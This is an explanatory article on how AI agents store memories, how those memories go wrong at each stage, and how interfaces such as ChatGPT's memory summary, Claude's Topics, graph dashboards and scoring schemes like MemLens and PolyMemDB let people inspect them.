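# Showing people what an AI agent remembers: memory graphs, evidence panels and confidence scores

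## What does an AI agent store, and what would a person want to check?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools like web search, a calendar or a code editor. Many agents now keep information between sessions, such as a user's preferences, the state of a project or what went wrong last time. This information, called agent memory, is stored outside the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The agent writes it, then later retrieves it and acts on it. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats agent memory as a data management system, separate from both the weights and the text a model reads in a single session.

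A stored belief is a statement in an agent's memory that the agent treats as true or probable, whether or not it is true. Calling it a belief does not imply that the agent has a mind. Stored beliefs can affect an agent's behaviour long after the conversation that produced them, and some are wrong, so developers have built interfaces for inspecting them, such as plain lists, dashboards that draw the memory as a graph, and panels that show the evidence for an entry and its probability.

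### How three messages become one stored belief

*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a memory system into seven stages: ingestion, memory construction, storage, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation and maintenance. In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a user called Maya writes on 2 March that she is off meat until Easter. A week later she asks for a lentil recipe because her sister, who is vegetarian, is coming on Friday. On 20 March she mentions that fish is fine for her. The system ends up with the entry "Maya is vegetarian", when an accurate one would read "Maya eats fish but no meat, until Easter".

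At ingestion, the system splits the raw stream of messages, files and tool results into units, which may be single turns, fixed-size chunks or whole sessions. A system that handles each message alone can't tell what "fish is fine for me" refers to. The stream also contains the agent's own replies, which can be wrong. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) planted false statements in the assistant's half of long simulated conversations, had the user not comment on them, and counted how many the memory systems ignored. On the shorter of two datasets, the share ranged from 45% for MemOS to 81% for Memobase, though Memobase also recorded only 15% of the true facts it should have. So if Maya's agent once writes "since you're vegetarian", the system may store that guess as a fact about her.

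Memory construction usually means that a language model reads the unit and writes down what seems worth keeping. Here "until Easter" can fall away, and the sister's diet can become Maya's. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, call this a summary failure; in one of their examples "deathly allergic to peanuts" shrinks to "allergic to peanuts". They tested four open-source systems on facts that hold only under a condition, such as a character who builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation reaches 8 out of 10. When the text spread the condition over several sentences, all four systems over-compressed it. Systems also leave things out altogether. On Chen and colleagues' shorter dataset the open-source system Mem0 recorded 43% of the facts it should have and MemOS 74%, and no system scored above 62% for the accuracy of what it did record. (Some of the authors work at MemTensor,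 which makes MemOS.)

The system then has to combine the new statement with what it already stores. In Mem0, a model compares the statement with existing entries and decides whether to add, update or delete. Maya's remark about fish should change the earlier entry. If the model treats the remark as unrelated, the store will hold both "Maya is vegetarian" and "Maya eats fish". Some memory systems keep conflicting entries on purpose, each with its own probability. A model can also overwrite the wrong entry. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a very small model replaced a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while a larger model of the same family kept the fact. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best system made 62% of the required updates correctly and Mem0 made about a quarter. Nearly all the other updates were never made,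 mainly because the systems had never extracted the entry that needed changing.

Suppose Maya asks for a restaurant on 28 March. Retrieval picks out the entries that look relevant, but it can miss some that she needs. *MemFail* includes chains of facts that a system must find one by one and combine, and the typical error on these was a failure to retrieve. Zhou and colleagues found that retrieval gets markedly worse as the time between the evidence and the question grows.

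During prompt assembly, the system copies the retrieved entries into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model then writes its reply, a step called generation. An entry in the prompt can still have no effect on the reply, since models often fail to use facts in the middle of a long text.

The last part is maintenance, because the entry goes out of date after Easter unless something revises it. Omri and colleagues describe maintenance as weak or absent in many current systems. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's own measure of keeping memories current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in June 2026, so about one test in four still failed.

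Someone who sees only the reply cannot tell which stage went wrong. Mao and colleagues point out that the extracted facts look well formed and the final answers read fluently in either case.

### Lists, vectors, graphs and weights

The simplest store is text that anyone can read, either a list of sentences or a file that the agent edits. *Metaphors for Memory* (Kim, Famelis and Arawjo, 2026) notes that users can audit a flat list of preferences more easily than other forms, but that the agent may perform worse because the list loses detail.

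A vector store adds an embedding to each entry. An embedding is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The system also embeds the question and returns the nearest entries. People can't interpret the numbers, so they have to inspect the text stored beside them. But they can't tell from the text which entries a question will retrieve. For example, "Somewhere nice for a birthday" may be closer to an entry about Maya's favourite Thai place than to the one about meat.

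A memory graph holds entities as nodes and relations as the edges between them. Each stored belief is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Maya, avoids, meat". *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) describes how systems such as Zep use a language model to extract triples from the conversation and attach times of creation and invalidation, which would let the graph record "until Easter". Zhou and colleagues found that graph-based systems handled changes of fact most reliably. But in Garg and colleagues' tests StructMem, a graph-based system, did well at linking one fact to the next and badly at gathering several parallel facts, such as the three kinds of hat a person likes to wear. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) divides the field in roughly this way, into linear, vector and structured storage, and puts both graphs and database tables in the structured group. Many systems combine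 several of these types.

None of these stores contains parametric knowledge, which is what a model knows through its trained weights, so even a complete list of stored entries leaves out some of what the agent acts on. If Maya's agent steers her away from marshmallows, it may be using a stored entry about meat and its parametric knowledge that gelatine comes from animals. A memory page could show the entry but not the fact about gelatine. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate external stores as the strongest form of memory for provenance, permissions and records of deletion, and memory in the weights as the weakest for auditing and deletion. Kim and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inspect a user's details once developers have trained them into a model.

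### Provenance, confidence and calibration

Provenance is the record of where a stored belief came from and how the system derived or changed it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes that each entry include its type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, a confidence value and a history of updates. It also recommends keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories separate. If "Maya is vegetarian" were marked as inferred and linked to the message of 9 March, Maya could spot the error in seconds.

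But provenance does not establish truth, because a link can correctly lead to a statement that was false from the start or has since become false. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic and traceable after someone has cancelled the booking.

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to a belief or an answer. It behaves like a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that for every value p, a share p of the statements with that score are true. If an agent stores 100 beliefs with a score of 0.9 and 100 with a score of 0.6, the scores are calibrated when 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are true. If only 70 of the beliefs scored 0.9 are true, that score overstates the agent's reliability by 20 percentage points.

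Calibration is a property of a set of statements, so nobody can check it on a single entry. If an agent stores "Maya is vegetarian" with a score of 0.8, finding out whether she is vegetarian can't show that 0.8 was the wrong score. Calibration also doesn't make scores useful by itself. In the calibrated case above, 150 of the 200 beliefs are true, so a system that scored every belief 0.75 would also be calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help Maya choose which entries to look at.

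### What there is to check, and who checks it

A person who opens an agent's memory may want to know what the agent has stored, why it stored it, or whether it used a memory in a particular answer. Each question requires different evidence, and an interface can help a lot with one and not at all with another.

Listing everything an agent holds can be hard because the store may have several parts. According to OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's memory, the same detail can be in the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it. A full list also shows more than the agent can retrieve. *MemAudit* (2026) compared everything in a store with what the normal search returned, and found that the search often missed evidence that was in the store. Maya might see the right entry on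 her memory page and still be recommended a steakhouse because the agent's search missed it.

When the system writes an entry, it has to record why the agent holds that belief (its provenance), because reconstructing the reason afterwards is guesswork.

Whether an agent uses what it remembers is the hardest thing to establish. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) ran paired tests on 1,000 preferences of simulated users across 16 systems. One test asked the agent about the preference directly, for example whether the user had any seasonal allergies. The other gave it a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, but didn't mention the preference. The best systems acted on about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was 16% with the whole history in its prompt and 55% when Mem0 supplied the memories. The share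 was lowest for preferences about health and therapy. An entry on a memory page is therefore poor evidence that the agent will take it into account. Nor does a reply that suits a user's preference show that the agent used a memory of it, because the match can be a coincidence.

The people who look also differ in what they already know. The user knows whether a belief about her own life is true and can correct it if she opens the page, but she knows little about how the system works. Developers and operators can read logs and rerun a query, but they don't know whether Maya eats fish. They want to know which stage fails and how often. They can find out with Garg and colleagues' grading procedure, which checks whether any trace of the fact is in the store, then whether the critical detail survived, then whether the search returned it, and finally whether the model used it. An auditor, such as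 a regulator or an outside researcher, has to establish that the account is complete. The company's own display isn't proof of that, so the auditor needs access to the whole store or to an independent copy of the data.

### What 2,050 ChatGPT memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) reports an audit of this kind. Eighty ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States, requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

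Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a user's request that ChatGPT remember or forget something. The system created the other 96% unprompted, based on a model's assessment of what would be useful. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they may have missed a few that were worded differently, but hardly enough to change the overall result.

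Under the GDPR's definitions, 28% of the entries contained personal data, and 7% contained sensitive data in the law's special categories, most often about health. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on an average of 74% of a sample. OpenAI states that it has trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details proactively unless the user asks. About half of the entries described a state of mind, such as a fear of failure over career decisions.

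The study also reports that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. That figure is the average share of an entry's words that occur somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The average share found in the triggering message alone was 47%. Word overlap is a weak test of faithfulness, because every word of "Maya is vegetarian" could appear in Maya's history even if it is her sister who is vegetarian.

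A second, more relevant measure is how well the user's history supports each entry. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the paper's authors rated 50 cases themselves and agreed with the model on about 94%. The inferred entries tend to be plausible extensions of what users said. For example, one user asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and the system stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The weakly supported entries include "User likes Nirvana", which came from a request for bands like Nirvana. Some of the entries rated unsupported are probably sound, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

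The weakly supported and unsupported entries total about 185, or nearly three for each user who had any memories. A person could review that many in a few minutes if the screen distinguished them from the other thirty or so. The ratings measure only whether the user said what the entry records. An entry that faithfully paraphrases Maya's message of 2 March would get a high rating even though it would be wrong by May.

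ChatGPT's memory has since changed, so Dash and colleagues' percentages describe the older list of single facts. OpenAI says ChatGPT used saved memories in 2024, supplemented them in 2025 with a background process called dreaming, and made dreaming the main system in 2026. Dreaming draws on many conversations at once and writes a prose profile, sorted under headings such as work and travel. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can read and correct this profile, and can see which information was used to personalise an answer. One sentence of the profile may draw on a dozen conversations, which makes it harder to trace than an entry based on one message.

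## What interfaces let a person see an agent's memory?

Maya can correct the entry about her diet only if her agent has a screen that shows it, and many memory systems don't have one. Kim and colleagues compared the architecture of 14 systems. In five of them, people can reach the memory only through an API (a programming interface) or a code library, so they have to write a program to read an entry. Another, Claude's Agent Skills, is a set of files with no interface of its own. The other eight display the memory, usually as a table, a chronological list or a chat log, often with a side panel for inspecting one entry.

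Six of the 14 systems store memory as a graph, but the survey lists none that display it as one. For example, Mem0 shows a table, and Semantic Commit, a research tool for revising a project's written requirements, shows a list with search and inspection panels. The survey misses some screens in commercial products. It lists Zep as having only an API, but Zep's dashboard displays memory as a graph.

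Kim and colleagues also recorded which operations each system supports. Here they compared 22 subsystems, counting separately each part of a product like ChatGPT that has its own controls. Their table gives these totals:

| Operation | Subsystems, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The user can edit memory directly | 19 |
| The system can edit memory without the user's approval | 14 |
| The system can edit memory with the user's approval | 3 |
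| The system shows which memories it used | 5, and 2 more in part |
| The system keeps a history of changes | 4, with 2 more in part and 2 by a workaround |
| The user can hide an entry without deleting it | 2 |
| The user can restore an earlier version | 1, with 1 more in part and 2 by a workaround |

Most systems let people fix an entry, but very few request approval before a change takes effect. Of the three that can, only Semantic Commit always requires it. The other two are parts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also edit without approval. For the narrower case of editing a single item, the survey records approval in five subsystems. Maya would usually have to discover the entry "Maya is vegetarian" herself, after the agent had begun to act on it.

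The survey covers only part of provenance. One row records whether a person can see which memories the agent consulted for a reply, but the survey has no row for whether a memory entry links back to the message it came from.

These totals describe a hand-picked group. Kim and colleagues started with well-known systems, used those to find others, and preferred systems with good documentation or open code. They also classified research systems as they were at publication. The totals are good evidence that some features are uncommon among prominent systems, but they don't show what percentage of the whole market has them.

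In their survey, Kim and colleagues also argue that missing features change how people behave. If deletion is permanent and there is no version history, people may avoid deleting anything, and the store fills with entries nobody trusts. They infer this from the designs and did not observe it. They do cite one observation from users, reported in the paper on the General User Model, a system that watches people work and writes statements about them. Participants wanted the system to check with them when it had low confidence in a statement.

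### Settings pages in ChatGPT and Claude

One of ChatGPT's two displays is the memory summary, a settings page that OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced in June 2026. It shows the prose profile that ChatGPT writes in the background. A user can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or choose "Don't mention this again". This last option reduces future references to the information but leaves the original chat or file in place.

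According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. For more detail, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers. But that answer is also generated text, so it can contain the same kinds of error as any other reply.

The other display, Sources, appears under a reply. OpenAI announced it as "memory sources" on 5 May 2026 in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). When ChatGPT personalises a reply, the user can open a list of what contributed to it, such as a past chat, saved memory, custom instruction, file or email. If Maya asked for a restaurant and got only vegetarian places, she could open Sources, find the saved memory and delete it. She could also mark a source as not relevant.

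Sources can also leave things out. OpenAI warns that the list may show only some of the most relevant past chats, rather than all the chats ChatGPT searched and referenced, so Maya can't rule out the 9 March chat just because it isn't listed. People who open a shared link to the conversation don't see the list at all. ChatGPT may also use a remembered diet or location in a web search, which changes the restaurants it can choose from before it writes a reply.

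Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. On some plans that list has search, sorting and a version history, and it is the only subsystem in the survey where a user can fully restore an earlier version. The newer profile may stay more current, but OpenAI describes no version history for it and no confidence score for either the list or the profile.

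OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no change to the summary or to Sources between 21 September and 30 October 2026. They do introduce another agent that accumulates memory, the "dot", which some subscribers have had since 29 September. A dot works continuously on its own cloud computer and uses its memory both in the app and in text messages. The notes mention no screen for reading that memory.

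Anthropic made the opposite change, replacing prose with a list, within about three months of the other company's. Its assistant Claude used to write a daily summary of a user's chats. Anthropic replaced this summary with separate entries sorted by category on 10 July 2026, according to its *Release notes*. On 25 August it put these entries on a page called Topics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files that a user can read, edit or delete one at a time. A correction applies to every later conversation.

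Anthropic promises more about Claude's memory page than OpenAI does about ChatGPT's. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that users can see exactly what Claude remembers and that everything is under Topics. A user can compare the page with a data export, which includes all memory data, though both come from Anthropic.

The help page describes no link from a topic to the chat it came from, and no date or confidence score. Maya could see that Claude has stored that she is vegetarian, but she would have to work out why herself. Deleting a chat does not delete the entries that came from it, so an entry can remain after its source is gone. When Claude searches old chats to answer a question, it does give citations that link to the original conversations, but chat search is separate from the stored topics.

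Claude also shows a notice when it saves certain memories. By default it does not store sensitive subjects such as health, but users can choose to include them (Anthropic's example is a gluten allergy). A notice then appears above the message box each time Claude saves a sensitive entry, so the user does not have to remember to check the settings page. Anthropic describes no such notice for other entries.

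The Topics page doesn't cover every memory that Anthropic's products keep. Claude Code has a separate memory, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026). In company accounts, if the organisation's owner turns memory off, Claude stops using the entries, but Anthropic keeps them, and employees can't view or delete them until the owner turns memory on again. Anthropic's audit log for large organisations records when an owner turns memory on or off, but not when a member edits an individual memory.

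### Plain files

The best-known memory file is CLAUDE.md, which holds lasting instructions and notes that Claude Code reads when working on a software project. It might record which commands run the tests or which folder the agent should leave alone. A person can open it in any text editor, see exactly what it contains, and change any line.

In the survey, CLAUDE.md allows every type of editing: by the user, by the agent with approval, and by the agent without approval. The file has no field for provenance or confidence, so a rule that a programmer wrote deliberately looks the same as a guess that the agent added last week. Programmers can partly make up for this with Git, a program that records successive versions of files, shows when a line changed and can restore an earlier version. Kim and colleagues count this as a workaround because these functions are not part of the memory system.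 It also depends on someone having saved the versions, and the date of a change does not show what the agent saw that led to it.

Anthropic also uses files for agents that run without a person watching. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory stored on a filesystem, which the agent reads and writes with the same tools it uses for other work. Several agents can share one store, with different permissions, and the product keeps audit logs. These logs matter more to a reader when a store is shared, because the agent that acts on a line may not be the one that wrote it.

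Files work well for people who already use text editors and Git. A page of project rules is easy to read, but it is hard to find an incorrect note in a long file.

### Memory as objects to move around

Two research systems tried letting people handle memories directly. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez, 2023) is a chat program that shows each piece of the conversation as a block on the screen, called a "memory object". At the time, most chatbots kept only as much of the conversation as fitted into the model's input, and users couldn't see what had dropped out or what might be making the model's answers worse.

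In Memory Sandbox, users can add, edit or delete a block, or hide it from the model. Hidden blocks turn grey. Users can also reorder blocks by dragging them, because models use information in some positions in a text better than in others. They can select several blocks and have the model summarise them. The summary replaces those blocks in what the model reads, and clicking it brings up the original conversation. Users can also open several conversations on one canvas and drag a block from one to another.

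Maya could use this to find the problem quickly by hiding her message about the lentil recipe, asking for a restaurant again and checking whether the reply changed. This test of what the agent uses is harder to run with a settings page or a text file. In the survey, Memory Sandbox is the only subsystem that lets users choose which of their own items the system can access.

Memory Sandbox's display can be accurate because the system has no search step and the model receives every visible block. An agent that retrieves a few entries from a large store would not receive them all. The system ran on GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues left user studies to future work, so they provide no evidence on whether people managed their agents any better.

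Memolet (2024) applies a similar idea to past conversations. Kim and colleagues describe an interface that shows earlier exchanges as cards on a two-dimensional canvas beside the chat. The user can group or hide the cards and choose which ones the model should draw on, and the interface shows which memories a reply referred to. The survey codes Memolet as letting users hide a memory but not rewrite or permanently delete it.

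Another problem with Memolet is that most rearranging of cards affects only the screen, because retrieval depends on embeddings, which stay fixed. A user would find this hard to notice, since moving cards together looks as though it should change which memories the agent retrieves together. Kim and colleagues point out that users may then blame the AI for ignoring them when the interface never passed their changes on to it.

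### Graph dashboards

People could browse a machine's beliefs long before language-model agents existed. In January 2010, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that read web pages and collected facts on subjects such as companies, cities and animals. Its public website listed recent beliefs with a confidence percentage and the date NELL learned each one, and visitors could vote them up or down. Visitors could also open a belief to see which of NELL's extraction methods supported it and which text patterns or web pages those methods had used. NELL's beliefs were about the world in general, so any visitor could judge many of them, which isn't true of an agent's beliefs about Maya.

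Current graph dashboards are mainly for developers. They differ considerably in what they show when a person opens a node or an edge.

Lyon's *A Tour of the Neo4j Agent Memory Service (NAMS)* describes an experimental service from Neo4j, a graph database company. The service's Memory Browser draws every entity as a node, coloured by type, such as person, organisation or location. Clicking a node opens a panel with its name, type, description, confidence score and "source stage", the part of the system that produced it. In Lyon's example the source stage is "llm", meaning that a language model extracted the entity. A second screen lists the same entities in a searchable, sortable table that also shows when each was last updated.

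The confidence score here applies to an entity, not a relation. A score of 0.95 on the node for Maya might mean that the system has very likely identified a person called Maya, but it would be little evidence that the edge from Maya to "vegetarian" is correct. Lyon describes a properties panel for nodes but not for edges, and doesn't explain how the service computes an entity's score.

The service shows a different confidence score on its page for duplicates. It checks each new entity against existing ones, first for identical names, then for similar spellings, then for similar meanings using embeddings. It merges high-scoring pairs automatically. Uncertain pairs, such as "J. Smith" and "John Smith" (92% in Lyon's example), go into a queue with the score and the matching method, and a person can confirm or reject each one. This is one of the few places where a commercial dashboard prompts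 people to review a memory instead of leaving them to find it. But the queue covers only whether two names refer to the same thing. If the system has recorded her sister's diet as Maya's, the two women can still be correctly separate in the graph, so the error won't appear in the queue.

A person can trace a belief back by following connections in the graph, which also contains messages and the agent's own steps. Lyon describes a path from a tool call to the entity it touched, and then to the message that first mentioned that entity. Conversation summaries link to the exact messages they condense. A developer who knows Neo4j's query language can also search the whole graph, for example for every message that mentions an organisation. The graph may be slightly out of date because the service extracts entities after accepting a message. The service's front page shows how far behind the extraction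 is.

Zep, which sells a graph memory for agents, lets developers ask questions about the graph. Its dashboard draws the graph of one user or one shared store, with a chat panel beside it. According to Zep's *Graph visualizer assistant*, a developer can ask how two entities connect, or which "episodes" (the original pieces of data) a fact came from. The panel lists the nodes and facts that the assistant cites below the answer, and a click highlights them in the drawing. The assistant can't add, change or delete anything.

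The panel also shows each retrieval step with its operation, inputs, result and duration, which helps a person check an answer that a language model wrote. It also shows where the view is partial. A search returns a ranked sample rather than every match, while a list of facts or entities has a marker showing whether more items remain. The drawing covers only part of a large graph, so if the assistant retrieves an entity that isn't in the drawing, the panel lists it under "Not on canvas".

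In these steps, the assistant runs its own searches when the developer asks. Suppose Maya's agent recommended the wrong restaurant on 28 March and a developer investigates on 2 April. The assistant can find the entry about meat and the message it came from, but that doesn't show that the agent found the same entry on 28 March. Zep offers developers the same search operations for their agents, so the developer could rerun the agent's query, but they would need a log from 28 March to know what the agent retrieved that day.

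Hindsight, a memory system from the company Vectorize, gives more detail about each item. *Your AI's Memory Is a Black Box. Constellation View Makes It Visible* describes a graph in which hovering over a node shows its text, linked entities, context, dates, tags, document references and an evidence count. A person can see whether a belief rests on one observation or several, and which documents to read. Vectorize mentions no confidence score. An evidence count is easier to understand than a probability, but it can also mislead, since five messages that repeat one mistake are not five independent reasons to believe it.

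Edge colours show how items are related. Blue links join items with similar meanings, teal links join items in time, amber links mark a shared entity and purple links mark a cause. Brighter nodes have more connections, but brightness does not indicate whether a memory is true, and Vectorize warns that a node may be bright merely because it is generic. The layout stays the same between visits, so a developer can compare the graph before and after changing what the system stores. Vectorize states that the graph is for people and does not affect what the agent retrieves. A second view shows which entities appear together in the same memories.

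Cognee, an open-source memory system, produces a web page focused on ownership. The page shows which organisation, user, agent and dataset each file belongs to, which agents can read or write the data, and which sessions agents have written. An optional setting adds the extracted entities and relations and connects each one to the file it came from. This lets a person trace a belief to a file, but if the file is a long chat, they still have to find the relevant sentence. The documentation describes no confidence score.

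In a shared installation, Cognee's page displays everyone's files and agents unless a developer limits it to the data each viewer may read. This limit is needed for privacy, but two people looking at the same memory may then see different graphs. An auditor would have to know which permissions applied to the graph.

### MemLens and the score that is not a confidence score

*MemLens* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), released in July, has the most elaborate dashboard among research systems. It gives each memory a number that measures how much the memory improves the agent's answers. A viewer could easily mistake this number for the probability that the memory is true.

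MemLens first splits an archived conversation into sentences, each of which is a memory unit. To find out what a group of units is worth, a small language model answers the user's original question with and without them, and a second model grades both answers. If *S* is a group of units and *q* the question, the value of the group is the difference between the two grades:

$$V_q(S) = \text{Score}(\text{answer to } q \text{ with } S) - \text{Score}(\text{answer to } q \text{ alone})$$

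The value of a single unit depends on which others are present, so MemLens uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed. It adds the unit to every possible group of the other units, measures the improvement each time and takes a weighted average. With *n* units in total, the value of unit *m* is:

$$\phi(m) = \sum_{S \text{ without } m} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V_q(S \cup \{m\}) - V_q(S)\bigr]$$

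Suppose Maya's agent has two entries, "Maya avoids meat" and "Maya does not eat meat". A restaurant recommendation scores 4 out of 10 without either entry and 8 with one or both. Whichever entry is added first raises the score by 4 points, and the second adds nothing. Each entry is worth 2 points on average across the two possible orders. Duplicates split the credit, which is a reason to merge them in a system that keeps only valuable entries.

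Ten units already have 1,024 possible groups, so MemLens estimates the values from a sample.

MemLens shows its results on three screens. The first uses colours to mark the high-value and low-value sentences in a conversation, and has a slider that sets the value below which MemLens discards a unit. As the user moves the slider, the screen shows how much of the conversation would be kept. The second screen draws the stored memory as a tree, with single sentences as the leaves and summaries above them. Clicking a node shows its contents. Links connect each summary to its sentences, so a reader can check what the summary left out. The same screen has a profile of the user, statistics on the stored memory and a word cloud. The third screen has a chat that uses the memory and a chart comparing answer quality, speed and cost under different ways of managing the memory.

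A false entry can score well on this scale. If the model that grades the answers has no information about Maya's fish suppers, it may give a high grade to a list of vegetarian restaurants, and "Maya is vegetarian" will look valuable. A true entry can score badly because MemLens scores a sentence against the question in the archived conversation. A passing mention of a peanut allergy in a chat about homework could fall below the threshold and be missing when Maya asks for a recipe. The small model that produces the test answers may also need reminders that a stronger one doesn't.

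Wei and colleagues demonstrate MemLens as a study assistant for database courses. They tested it on more than 2,000 conversations in which a language model played the student, with 500 questions and reference answers. They report a better balance of quality, speed and cost than with other strategies. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether a person using the slider would make good choices about what to keep.

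### What each interface shows

The table leaves out features that belong to other parts of the same product. "None described" means the developer's own description mentions no such feature.

| Interface | What a person sees | Confidence score | Source or evidence | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory summary and Sources | A prose profile, and a list under personalised replies | None described | Some of the chats, files and memories used | Correct or delete information, mark a source as not relevant |
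| Claude's Topics | A list of short entries | None described | None described for a topic | Edit or delete each entry |
| CLAUDE.md | The whole file | No | Dates and versions, if the project uses Git | Any line |
| Memory Sandbox | The conversation as blocks | No | The original text behind a summary | Edit, hide, reorder, summarise, share or delete blocks |
| Memolet | Past conversations as cards | No | The memories a reply referred to | Group, choose or hide cards |
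| NELL's website | A list of beliefs and a page for each entity | Yes, for each belief | Extraction method, text patterns and web pages | Vote on a belief |
| Neo4j's Memory Browser | A graph, with a table of entities on another page | Yes, for each entity | Source stage, and messages linked in the graph | Confirm or reject duplicates on a separate page |
| Zep's visualizer and assistant | A graph with a chat panel | None described | Original episodes, on request | Nothing through the assistant |
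| Hindsight's Constellation View | A graph with coloured links | None described | Evidence count, dates and document references | None described |
| Cognee's provenance view | A graph of owners, agents and files | None described | The file behind each entity | None described |
| MemLens | Coloured sentences and a memory tree | No, a usefulness score instead | Sentences behind each summary | The threshold for keeping a memory |

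## How is the probability of a stored fact calculated?

Few of the interfaces above show a confidence score, but several research papers describe how a system can compute one. In the simplest method, a language model reads the evidence for a belief and outputs a score. Other systems score each observation and combine the scores with a formula, or count how often acting on a belief has worked.

### Combining observations in PolyMemDB

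*PolyMemDB* (Wang and Lu, 2026) describes a memory graph that records new evidence without overwriting the existing belief. Each triple has a list of relevant observations, from oldest to newest. Each observation has a date, a polarity (supporting or opposing the triple) and a confidence between 0 and 1 that a language model assigns.

Older observations count for less. If a triple has *T* observations, and observation *i* has confidence *c*, its weight is:

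$$w_i = c_i \, \lambda^{T-i}$$

Here λ is a decay factor no greater than 1. In Wang and Lu's example, λ = 0.8, so the newest observation keeps its full confidence, the one before it keeps 80% and the one before that keeps 64%.

The system combines the supporting weights into one number, P⁺, and the opposing weights into another, P⁻:

$$P^+ = 1-\prod_{\text{supporting}}(1-w_i) \qquad\qquad P^- = 1-\prod_{\text{opposing}}(1-w_i)$$

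This calculation is called the noisy-OR rule. It treats each observation's weight, *w*, as the chance that the observation alone is enough to establish the point. Multiplying the values of 1 − *w* gives the chance that none of the observations is enough, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one is.

Suppose the triple "Maya, is, vegetarian" has three observations. A model assigns 0.7 to her remark about being off meat and 0.5 to the request for a lentil recipe, both as support, and 0.8 to her remark about fish, as opposition. After decay the weights are 0.448, 0.4 and 0.8, so P⁺ is about 0.67 and P⁻ is 0.80. PolyMemDB then splits the evidence into four states:

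| State | Wang and Lu's name | Formula | Maya's triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Positive drive | P⁺ × (1 − P⁻) | 13% |
| Opposition only | Negative inhibition | P⁻ × (1 − P⁺) | 26% |
| Conflict | Evidence conflict | P⁺ × P⁻ | 54% |
| No evidence | Absence of evidence | (1 − P⁺) × (1 − P⁻) | 7% |

Finally, the system reduces the four states to a net reliability score, *R*, which runs from −1 to 1:

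$$R = (\text{support only} - \text{opposition only}) \times (1 - \text{conflict} - \text{no evidence})$$

For Maya's triple, *R* is about −0.05. PolyMemDB passes *R* and the four states to the language model that writes the answer. Wang and Lu present the system as a conference demonstration and report no accuracy tests, so there is no evidence yet that triples with a higher *R* are more often true.

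### Alice and Project Apollo

In one of Wang and Lu's demonstrations, someone asks whether Alice was actively contributing to Project Apollo in September 2024. The memory covers ten months, during which the client froze the budget, Alice's employer moved her to another account in the third quarter, and she later returned and delivered the project successfully.

The support-only state comes to 47.2% and the conflict state to 52.3%, which leaves 0.5% for the other two states. P⁺ is the sum of the support-only and conflict figures, about 0.995, and P⁻ is the conflict figure divided by P⁺, about 0.526. The supporting evidence is therefore close to the maximum, and the opposing evidence is moderate. *R* is about 0.22.

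The correct answer is no, although *R* is positive. The question concerns one month, but these numbers all summarise the whole ten months, with the most weight on the latest observations. *R* would be the same for a question about the month in which Alice delivered the project, where the answer is yes. PolyMemDB answers correctly because it retrieves the September records, which have negative polarity and mention the temporary reassignment. According to Wang and Lu, the low score prompts the model to rely on dated records over the overall pattern. *R* is therefore useful as a warning of a mixed history, but a person checking the answer would need the record and its date.

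### Why the reliability score is not a probability

The four states always add up to 1, because P⁺ and 1 − P⁺ add up to 1, and so do P⁻ and 1 − P⁻. Removing conflict and no evidence from the total therefore leaves support only plus opposition only. If *A* is the support-only state and *I* the opposition-only state, the formula becomes:

$$R = (A - I)(A + I) = A^2 - I^2$$

Very different bodies of evidence can therefore produce the same score. Whether P⁺ and P⁻ are both 0.9 or both 0.1, *A* and *I* are both 0.09 and *R* is 0. But the largest state is conflict in the first case and no evidence in the second, each with a share of 81%. A user would want to read the records to settle the conflict, but would need new information in the second case. Wang and Lu recommend checking which of the four states is largest when *R* is close to 0.

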